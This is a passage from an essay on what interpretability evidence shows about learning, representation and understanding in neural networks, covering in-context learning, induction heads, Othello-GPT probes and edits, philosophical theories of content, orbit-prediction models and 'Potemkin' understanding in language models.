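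Raventós and colleagues called the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks the network trained on. But ridge regression is optimal for the population those tasks came from, so Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the right question is under what assumptions the behaviour is Bayesian. They disagree about the standard, not about what the networks do. Somebody who wants a network to handle new tasks should use the population as the standard, whether or not the resulting behaviour is called Bayesian.

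Wurgaft and colleagues also tried to predict which strategy a transformer would adopt. They trained networks on urns, linear regression and a classification task, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. They then treated training itself as a choice between the two strategies. In simplified notation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the average penalty on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex the memorizing strategy is. Early in training, N is small, so the simpler strategy has the advantage. As N grows, memorizing may take over. With more tasks there is more to memorize, so ΔC rises and the switch to memorizing comes later.

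The formula has three adjustable constants: α, γ and one inside ΔC. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of networks from some training conditions, then predicted the outputs in others without using the weights. The fit was very close, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression, where 1 means perfect prediction. Networks trained on many tasks also drifted slowly towards memorizing, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed.

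Calling this account "rational" is generous, because the calculation takes the networks' bias towards simplicity as given and estimates its strength from their behaviour. When Wurgaft and colleagues enlarged part of the network, it memorized more, and the fitted penalty for complexity went down. Until someone measures that penalty independently, the lower value mostly restates the finding that the enlarged network memorized more. But the account also made correct predictions about conditions that weren't used to fit it, which an analysis that only rationalized past behaviour could not do.

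In these experiments, networks could generalize first and memorize later, the opposite of grokking. This is probably because memorizing the tasks gave a better training score than generalizing did. In modular addition, stored answers and the rule both fit the training pairs perfectly, and weight decay favoured the rule. More training can therefore move a network towards a rule or away from one.

### Gradient descent within a single pass

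Bayesian accounts specify what a system should predict, but not how it computes the prediction. The best-known proposal for how a transformer does this is that it learns from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. This is the same kind of gradual correction that trains its weights, but it takes place in its activations.

Take the examples "input 1, output 2" and "input 2, output 4", followed by the new input 3. The task is to find a number w such that w times the input gives the output. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly changes w in the direction that reduces the squared errors. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives:

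w = 0.1 × Σ xᵢyᵢ = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1

The prediction for an input of 3 is therefore 3. A second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and further steps bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

We can also write the first prediction as 0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × 3). This compares each earlier input with the new one by multiplying them, weights that example's output by the product, and adds up the results. An attention layer does much the same thing to set how much it draws on each earlier token. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that one simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent, and that transformers trained on regression problems came to behave similarly. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructed transformers that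 carry out gradient descent or ridge regression. The method that best matched a trained network depended on the network's number of layers and the noise in the data.

A network could fit both this proposal and the Bayesian one. If the prior and the noise are both normally distributed, the Bayesian prediction for linear regression is the ridge regression prediction, and gradient descent is one way to calculate it.

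In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) doubt that the result applies to language models. They object that the supporting experiments use hand-built weights or networks trained specifically to learn from examples, while a language model trains on ordinary text. They compared in-context learning in LLaMA 7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently and responded differently to the order of the examples.

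That is good evidence against a close match in that model, though a transformer might use a form of gradient descent that the comparison didn't include. The regression results support a more limited claim, that a network can learn something new while its weights stay fixed. Wu uses von Oswald and colleagues' work this way, to show that the definition of learning can't require weights to change.

### Induction heads

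The best-known finding at the level of implementation is about induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. One attention head has already added to "Potter" the information that "Harry" came before it. A head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Potter" and make it more likely as the next token.

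Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appeared during a short period early in training, when models also became much better at using earlier text. In small models, removing the heads reduced this ability. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so other mechanisms could be involved.

The list of heads describes the implementation, while "find what followed this token last time and copy it" describes the organization, a procedure that other components could also carry out. The finding also doesn't show that the model learns from examples in the usual sense. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on this measure by remembering the names in a story, without working out any rule. Copying alone would not solve the regression problem above, since the answer, 6, doesn't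 appear among the examples.

### How far learning from examples extends

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but that only experiments can show how well it works. He tested several language models on a large scale, controlling for memorization, prompt wording and differences between the examples and the test cases. In-context learning was effective, but its generalization to unseen tasks was limited. Accuracy also varied considerably between formally similar tasks.

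If a model had learned a general method for one task, we might expect it to do a formally similar one too. De Wynter's results therefore count against crediting these models with a general ability to learn from examples, but a particular model may still have learned a particular task if it improved because of the examples.

### Map users and mapmakers

Perfect use of what it has learned doesn't show that a system can learn more. Wu's main example involves two systems with the same map of six places and the same route-finding procedure, which searches outward from the starting point, one link at a time. Each can identify which places connect and find the shortest route between any two, including routes that nobody has asked about before.

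Both systems then receive reports about a new environment with six places. The reports specify whether each of the fifteen possible links (6 × 5 ÷ 2) exists. The first system draws a new map from them, while the second keeps its old one. Before the reports arrived, the two systems gave the same answer to every possible question about the old map, so such questions could not have revealed this difference.

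What a system can learn also depends on the form of the information. A system might be able to learn any new rule that someone states, such as "a device belongs to the category if it has a trigger and a charge", but be unable to infer the same rule from labelled devices, even when the labels leave only one possibility. Another system might infer the rule from well-chosen devices but choose badly when it has to pick them itself, for example by repeatedly asking about a device whose label would be the same under every possible rule.

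Wu distinguishes five kinds of evidence and pairs each with the claim it supports and a further claim that it leaves open:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects what it does | It can recognize that thing across those variations | It can learn to recognize new things |
| It applies a rule or structure by a procedure known to work | It can handle the whole domain of the procedure, including untested cases | It can discover the rule or structure |
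| It repeatedly acquires rules from complete descriptions | It can learn from descriptions | It can learn from examples without a description |
| It repeatedly acquires rules from observations that identify them | It can learn from such observations | It can choose informative observations and investigate by itself |
| It keeps and reuses what it acquired after interruptions | It can retain it under those conditions | It can retain it for longer or in other conditions |

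These aren't successive stages. One system could keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another could make an excellent map and lose it at the end of the session.

Wu puts the modular addition network in the second row. Nanda and colleagues' analysis explains why the network gives the right answer for pairs it never trained on, so it supports a claim about the whole addition table, but it doesn't suggest that the finished network could infer subtraction from a few examples. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn networks belong in the fourth row because they learn about an urn from draws. We also have to say which urns, because a memorizing network can learn only which of its training urns the draws came from, while a generalizing one can learn about new urns too.

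Wu claims only that perfect use of a map doesn't logically guarantee the ability to make one. One possible system is enough to show this, even if he designed that system to fail, as he did with the second map system. The design would matter if he were claiming that real models are like it. He accepts that other evidence can make the ability likely, such as a record of learning successfully in similar conditions or a known learning mechanism.

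### The level of the learning problem

Researchers who compare learning in machines with learning in people have to decide which features of the machines to compare. Rothschild argues for looking at the learning problem and the general form of the learning procedure rather than the details of transformers or backpropagation (the method for calculating how each weight affects the error). He places this comparison at Marr's computational level. A lesson at this level could apply to people even if their brains contain nothing like a transformer.

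Rothschild finds that many successful systems solve some version of the same problem, which is to produce an output, compare it with a target and reduce the error. Language models predict a missing word, and the text itself supplies the target. Image generators learn by predicting the noise added to a picture. A chess program can learn to predict how promising a position is by using its own later estimates as targets. Rothschild admits that almost any learning problem can be described this way, but he finds it significant that, for language, images and games, the description led to problems that networks could solve.

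He concludes that this supports a modest form of associationism, the view that learning is a gradual adjustment of associations in response to experience. But this conclusion is partly about a level below Marr's top one, because making many small corrections to a set of weights is a procedure for solving the problem. A system could solve the same problem another way, for instance by testing explicit hypotheses. Judging whether people learn gradually in this sense therefore requires evidence about their learning procedure.

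Rothschild's level suits broad comparisons between kinds of learners, but it is too general to establish what a particular network has learned. The modular addition network had the same learning problem and training procedure throughout, but it was relying on stored answers at epoch 1,400 and using a rule by epoch 14,000.

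## Judging the claim that a system represents something

A claim about what a network has learned is about how it changed, while a claim about what it represents is about a state inside it. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Every network has representations in that sense, so we learn nothing about how a particular network works from the claim that it has them. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something more demanding by the word, so their version of the claim can be false.

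### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three widely accepted conditions from that literature and turned each into a test for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property X if it meets all three:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about X.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
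- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent X for some input.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher is assuming that some of BERT's activations represent parts of speech, and that they misrepresent this word.

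We test whether activations h carry information about X by checking whether a probe can predict X from h. The amount of information is H(X) − H(X | h), the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's average penalty can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. For random digits, the uncertainty about parity is 1 bit, so if a probe for parity has an average penalty of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

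To test whether a system uses information about X, a researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about X, then checks whether the system's output gets worse. The change should leave other information intact, which is difficult. For example, given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". If BERT loses this preference after we remove information about which nouns are singular, the reason might be that we also damaged its information about the sentence's structure. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give about the same predictions as before. Nobody can check every other property, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

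The test for misrepresentation changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, misrepresenting the word helps explain why BERT misjudges the sentence.

Information (what a state encodes) and use (what later steps do with it) both concern the network's organization. Researchers can investigate them by measuring and changing activations, although they need labels for X to train the probe. Misrepresentation also involves the normative interpretation. Somebody has to decide that "noun" is the right label and that accepting the sentence is the better output, and researchers can't determine either from the activations.

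After twenty 1s, the capped counter's count stands at 15. The same activations are wrong if the count represents the number of 1s so far, but right if it represents "the number of 1s, or 15 if there are more". Under the first interpretation, the count's error explains why the network outputs 1 when the correct answer is 0.

### Does a representation have to be able to go wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts similar conditions on information and use but sees no need for the third. He argues that a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself, because the result also depends on how the system uses it. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do perfectly well by staying on them.

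But the highway map does misrepresent the side streets, so it meets Harding's condition. The example does undermine her test, which works only for errors that affect the task. Correcting the side streets would not improve a journey along the highways, so a researcher who looked only for better results would miss the error.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a task. My map of Toronto should help explain how I get from any point in the city to any other, not only how I make one journey. This objection is a good reason to test a state on several tasks before describing it in general terms. When researchers have tested only one task, they should name that task in their claim.

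### Othello-GPT and its training

The best-known test of whether a sequence predictor represents anything beyond its sequences uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

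In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. *From States to Dynamics*, a later analysis, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, and nothing in the tokens showed which squares were neighbours. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

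On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games. They excluded every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the possible games. When they tested the network on the full range of games, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network doesn't look up stored sequences. The result rules out a table of whole games, but not smaller tables or shortcuts, and it isn't direct evidence that the network keeps track of the board.

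### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and a linear probe became more accurate than the non-linear one had been:

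| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Non-linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

Linear probes did poorly at identifying disc colours because a disc's colour depends on two facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. Changing either fact alone changes the colour, so working out the colour from them is an XOR, or parity, problem, which no linear probe can solve. A linear probe can still recognize empty squares. On average about 53% of squares hold discs, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed colours by tossing a coin would be wrong on about 26% of squares. The linear probes for colour did only slightly better than this.

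Li and colleagues checked that the non-linear probes weren't calculating the board themselves by training the same kind of probes on an untrained Othello network. The error there never fell below 25.4%, so the original probes depended on something that training had put into the network's activations.

A high score can exaggerate how much of the board the network tracks, because part of the board is easy to predict. A disc never leaves its square, so anyone can find the empty squares from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the network's activations with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Only accuracy above that baseline shows that the network tracks the colour changes. By this measure, the evidence that the network tracks the board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

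These results show that the network meets the information condition. They also show that a researcher's conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of labels, since someone who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the network held little information about the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network used the board information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe decoded a different board, such as one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They edited several successive layers because the later layers would otherwise partly restore the original disc. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board.

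If the edited board allows ten legal moves, the researchers compare them with the network's ten most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list counts as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the edit to 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 2.59 errors without the edit and 0.06 with it. Such positions never appeared in its training data, so it could not have relied on moves that followed them there.

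Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

These experiments are good evidence for use for two further reasons. First, the predicted legal moves elsewhere on the board were mostly correct, so the edits can't have damaged the information about other squares much. This partly meets Harding's requirement that other information stay the same. Second, the direction that reveals who owns a disc also changes the predicted moves, unlike with the parasite features described earlier.

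The edits also show that the activations can misrepresent the board. For example, an edit can make them indicate a black disc on E6 when the game so far has put a white one there. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if E6 were black, although some are illegal on the real board. Undoing the edit corrects both the activations and the predictions. This meets Harding's condition, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle.

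It doesn't show that misrepresentation explains the errors the network makes without interference. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the network predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, which leaves 34 failures. For each failure, a researcher could check whether the activations were wrong about a square that mattered to the illegal move, correct that square, and see whether the prediction became legal. Errors were more common after a player had to pass, where accuracy was 98.67%. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network may have confused the two players' discs.

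### Many local rules

The claim that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board leaves open how it does so. In 2024, researchers who analysed the network's components found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, then certain discs in that row probably now belong to that player. The researchers couldn't exclude the possibility that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only these rules.

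*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) to look for individual neurons that follow rules about the board. The paper describes the network as first updating its record of the board and then using that record to find legal moves.

That two-step account is too simple for the later part of a game. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the whole board became readable and at which layer the legal moves did. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes became readable in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Near the end, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112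 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to predict legal moves, at least one of which uses the board.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* emphasizes that the legality of a move depends on discs across the entire board and not on a simple local feature. This is true of the full list of legal moves, but whether a given square is legal depends only on the straight lines through it, which contain at most 25 other squares. Many local rules could therefore be enough to identify the legal moves, provided they cover the patterns that come up.

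A network that works out the board from many local rules can still represent it, just as a person can work out a ship's position from several rough clues and mark it on a chart. The evidence for local rules does count against a different claim, about how the computation is organized, that the network has found the short rule in the Othello rulebook and applies it everywhere. A collection of local rules should fail on unusual patterns that none of the rules fits, while a general procedure should work on those patterns as well as on common ones.

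### What Othello-GPT shows about world models

The evidence supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents which discs belong to the player about to move and uses this information to predict legal moves. According to Wu, the computer scientist Andrew Ng went further in 2023, taking Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, with some qualification, understand the world.

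Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends partly on what the phrase means. If it means a record of the current state of something outside the list of moves, the network has one. Often it means a model of how actions change that state, that could be used for planning. There is some evidence for this too. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move changed the disc there. Subtracting it reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not changed. But this direction only records what the latest move did, so it doesn't show that the network can compute the board a possible move would produce and use the result to choose a move.

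Othello-GPT is weaker evidence about language models in general. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, developed similar board features when trained on Othello moves, so the finding isn't peculiar to one architecture. But Othello has a small board, exact rules and millions of complete records, while ordinary text describes a world with no fixed list of squares and leaves most things out. The Othello result shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce a representation of what lies behind it. Testing whether a language model represents, say, the layout of a building in a story requires separate probes and interventions.

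The quality of the training data matters even within Othello, since networks trained on championship games did worse on the tests by Vafa and colleagues. Wu also points out that using a representation of one game doesn't show that a system can work out the rules of a new one.

### Why the state counts as being about the board

Othello-GPT's activations carry information about things other than the board, such as the moves so far and the legal next moves. In the random games, a program generated the moves without a physical board. Philosophers disagree about what would make the activations represent the board rather than one of these other things.

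According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a system's state represents a thing if it has an exploitable relation to that thing and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a function. The relation can be a correlation or a correspondence like that between a map and a city. The function must be an outcome that the system produces reliably and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilized.

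Othello-GPT fits this account well. It reliably predicts legal moves, and training stabilized that outcome. The activations for each square correlate with who owns the disc there, and later layers use these activations to find legal moves. The account also explains why "mine" describes the content better than "black". Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so ownership explains the network's success more directly than colour does.

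The case for a map-like correspondence is weaker. Li and colleagues plotted the direction that their probes used for each square, and neighbouring squares tended to be near each other in the plot, roughly as on the board. But the plot for an untrained network also showed a jumbled version of the grid. On Shea's account, the arrangement would matter only if the network exploited it, and a plot can't show whether the network does.

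Geiger and colleagues focus on the part of such theories that concerns internal processes. What a state represents depends on its role in an algorithm, so we first need to know which algorithm the network implements. If we place too few limits on the alignment map, we can attribute almost any algorithm to the network, and with it almost any representation. The Othello result is fairly safe from this objection because a single linear direction for each square was enough.

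Teleosemantics relies more on history, extending Millikan's account of biological function to content. In her version, a state's content is the condition that had to hold in order for the parts using that state to do what they were selected to do. In Othello-GPT, training preserved the weights that write and read each disc's ownership because they lowered the average penalty, which they did because the activations matched the board. So the activations are supposed to match the board, and they misrepresent it when they don't.

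Training on different games may give similar states different functions. In the network trained on random games, Li and colleagues found that the discs with the strongest influence on a predicted move were nearly always those that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too. That network was trained to predict experts' moves, so some of its states may represent the strength of a position as well as who owns which disc.

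The frog that snaps at flies poses an old problem for teleosemantics. In the frog's past, flies and small dark moving things nearly always went together, so it isn't obvious which of them its visual signal represents. Othello-GPT's training raises the same problem. "The board according to the rules" and "whatever arrangement best predicts the next move in these 20 million games" may agree on every game in the training set but differ elsewhere, just as parity and "parity up to ten digits" do. Most language models add another complication because they are trained in several stages with different objectives. Harding also leaves open whether in-context learning could give a state a function of its own.

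The philosopher Frances Egan rejects the search for a fact that would settle such questions. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) she separates a computational theory proper, which specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, from the everyday content that theorists give to its states. That content is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the task that interests the theorist, and it may change with the theorist's interests.

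For Othello-GPT, the theory proper would describe how the layers transform lists of numbers and which directions affect the output. The gloss is "This direction means that the disc on E6 is mine", which is useful because we want to know how the network predicts legal moves. A researcher who wanted to compress game records might describe the same direction by the tokens it makes more likely, without mentioning a board. On Egan's view, neither description has to be wrong.

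Some glosses are still better than others. The board gloss predicted what would happen on positions that no game could reach, and a gloss that treated the activations only as a list of moves played could not describe those positions. But if Egan is right, an edited activation is an error only under the gloss, so Harding's condition on misrepresentation concerns our explanation as well as the network.

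The theories differ most clearly on a network with no training history. If someone filled in weights at random and, by coincidence, got an exact copy of Othello-GPT, the copy would give the same outputs and respond to edits in the same way. Teleosemantics implies that its states don't represent the board, because nothing selected them for doing so. Shea's account also requires something to have stabilized the copy's success, so on that account its states would have no content at first. Egan could apply the board gloss to the copy at once, for the same reasons as to the original.

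For trained systems, this disagreement rarely affects which experiments to run, because each theory gives some role to the internal state's correlation with the board and to its effect on the network's moves. The choice of theory matters when two contents fit the same experiments and someone wants to determine which output is a mistake. Shea's account gives the most guidance there, because it favors the content that best explains a success that training has made reliable. If two contents explain that success equally well, Egan's advice to treat the choice between them as ours seems right.

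### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues made a much more ambitious claim in the title of a paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced the idea of a global workspace in the 1980s. He proposed that the mind's many specialized processes all have access to a shared store of limited capacity. The title therefore asserts that certain states represent things, that the model can put their content into words, and that together they work as a shared store.

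Harding's conditions help separate the evidence needed for each part of this claim. Suppose a model is given a story in which somebody puts a key in a drawer. If the model's internal state carries information about the key's location, a probe should be able to recover the location from that state, and do so more accurately than the same probe on an untrained model. To test whether the model uses the state, researchers could replace it with the state from another story, in which the key is in a car. If the model's answer then places the key in the car, the state affects its output.

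For the state to count as a workspace, the same swap should also change the model's answers when it plans how the character could get the key or lists what the drawer contains. If the swap changed the direct answer in 95 of 100 stories but these other answers in only 5, the state would control the model's reports without being a shared store. Researchers would need to test separately whether the state has limited capacity, for instance by checking whether adding objects to the story pushes earlier ones out of it.

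If researchers pick out states because the model can describe them, its ability to describe them is no longer independent evidence that it uses them. That evidence then has to come from the tests on other tasks.

The condition on misrepresentation needs two standards here. After the swap, "the key is in the car" is false according to the story but accurately reports the state that the researchers put in. An experiment that counts such answers as correct tests whether the model can report its own states. Testing whether those states are right about the story requires a separate score.

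## Judging the claim that a system understands something

Two people can agree that Othello-GPT represents the board and still disagree about whether it understands Othello. Even if they accept every measurement of the network, one might require only that a player make legal moves, while the other expects a player to explain why corners are valuable. Claims about understanding therefore depend more on the normative interpretation than claims about learning or representing do.

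People usually judge understanding by several standards: whether someone can explain a thing, draw the right inferences from it, apply it to unfamiliar cases, and correct mistakes about it. A system may meet one standard and fail another. For example, the three-unit bit flip applies the parity rule to sequences of any length, but it can't explain why reversing a sequence leaves its parity unchanged, since it can only output 0 or 1. Lin treats "thinks like humans" and "has no understanding at all" as two forms of the same misconception, and recommends asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably. This helps only if we also decide which tasks matter for understanding.

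### Sentences, reasons and subjects

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. The connections that matter are different for a sentence, a reason and a whole subject.

Someone who understands the sentence "Nobody but Ann returned the key" can infer that Ann returned it and that Ben didn't. Evidence that a system understands it includes drawing such inferences correctly, recognizing paraphrases, and responding differently to sentences that look similar but differ in meaning, such as "Nobody, not even Ann, returned the key". Researchers can also swap the state inside the network that seems to record who returned the key, which should change the answers to all the related questions together.

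Understanding why something is true takes more than knowing the reason. Suppose a system has read that a pendulum clock runs slow in summer because heat lengthens its rod. It can repeat this without understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why involves abilities, such as explaining the reason in one's own words and drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. We could ask what the clock would do in a cold cellar (run fast) or with a heavier weight at the same point on the rod (keep almost the same time). Good answers are evidence of understanding, provided the system couldn't have copied them.

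Understanding a subject, such as mechanics, comes in degrees. A high exam score is fairly weak evidence of it, because a student can earn one by memorizing many separate facts. A tester learns more by asking which results depend on which others, what we would have to give up if one proved false, and which method suits an unfamiliar problem. When testing for self-correction, the tester should question right answers as well as wrong ones, because a system that changes its answer whenever someone questions it will correct its errors but also abandon its right answers.

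### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the same force that makes objects fall on Earth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also arrives at something like Newton's explanation.

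A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems, predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on small amounts of data for other tasks. They reasoned that how a learner generalizes from a few examples shows which cases it treats as alike. Suppose we use a few examples to teach the parity network to call odd sequences red and even ones blue. If it already groups sequences by parity, it should label new ones correctly, but if it groups them by their last digit, it will make mistakes. The bearer in such a test is the network together with the fine-tuning procedure.

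According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the correct forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to summarize its predictions. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

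Two checks make the result more convincing. A planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path. The researchers included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the effect of distance to be worked out. They also applied a simple prediction method to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

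The experiment shows that the network failed to extend the examples as Newton's law would, but we shouldn't read the strange formulas as laws that the network follows. If no short formula fits its predictions, the search may fit the peculiarities of each sample and find a different formula every time.

The results for Othello were more mixed. The researchers took a network trained on game moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. But training on moves helped a transformer learn other facts about the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that earlier training.

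Vafa and colleagues also tried three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The models may have failed to recognize this, or made errors in a long list of calculations. We would need to repeat the test with current models, telling them what the numbers measure and not requiring long calculations, before drawing conclusions about what such models understand about gravity.

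### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network's codes for these tokens started out random, so at first the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of only 0.86. A network that encodes position this poorly will have difficulty calculating a force that depends on distance.

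Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's account requires only two, because for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

They used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse in each network's activations:

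| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that the network with a long history works like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, and that the network with a short history works like Newton. The long-history network predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting networks for accuracy would have favoured the one whose method explains less.

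This is a good reply to the claim that the earlier result shows a general limit of transformers, but it is weaker evidence that the short-history network calculates forces. Liu and colleagues used only probes, which could find a force that the network never calculated. By the equation above, the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the previous, current and predicted positions, so a probe could recover it from any layer that contains all three. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. To show that the network understands why planets move as they do, we would want to change the supposed force inside it and see whether the predicted path changes correctly. We would also want correct predictions for a sun of twice the mass.

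### Correct definitions and wrong applications

GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, but it recognized the failure when asked about the result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

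They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these later answers that were wrong. For classification, where guessing gives the right answer half the time, they doubled this share so that 1 means no better than chance:

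| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers actually wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question the exams people use to judge language models. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every example.

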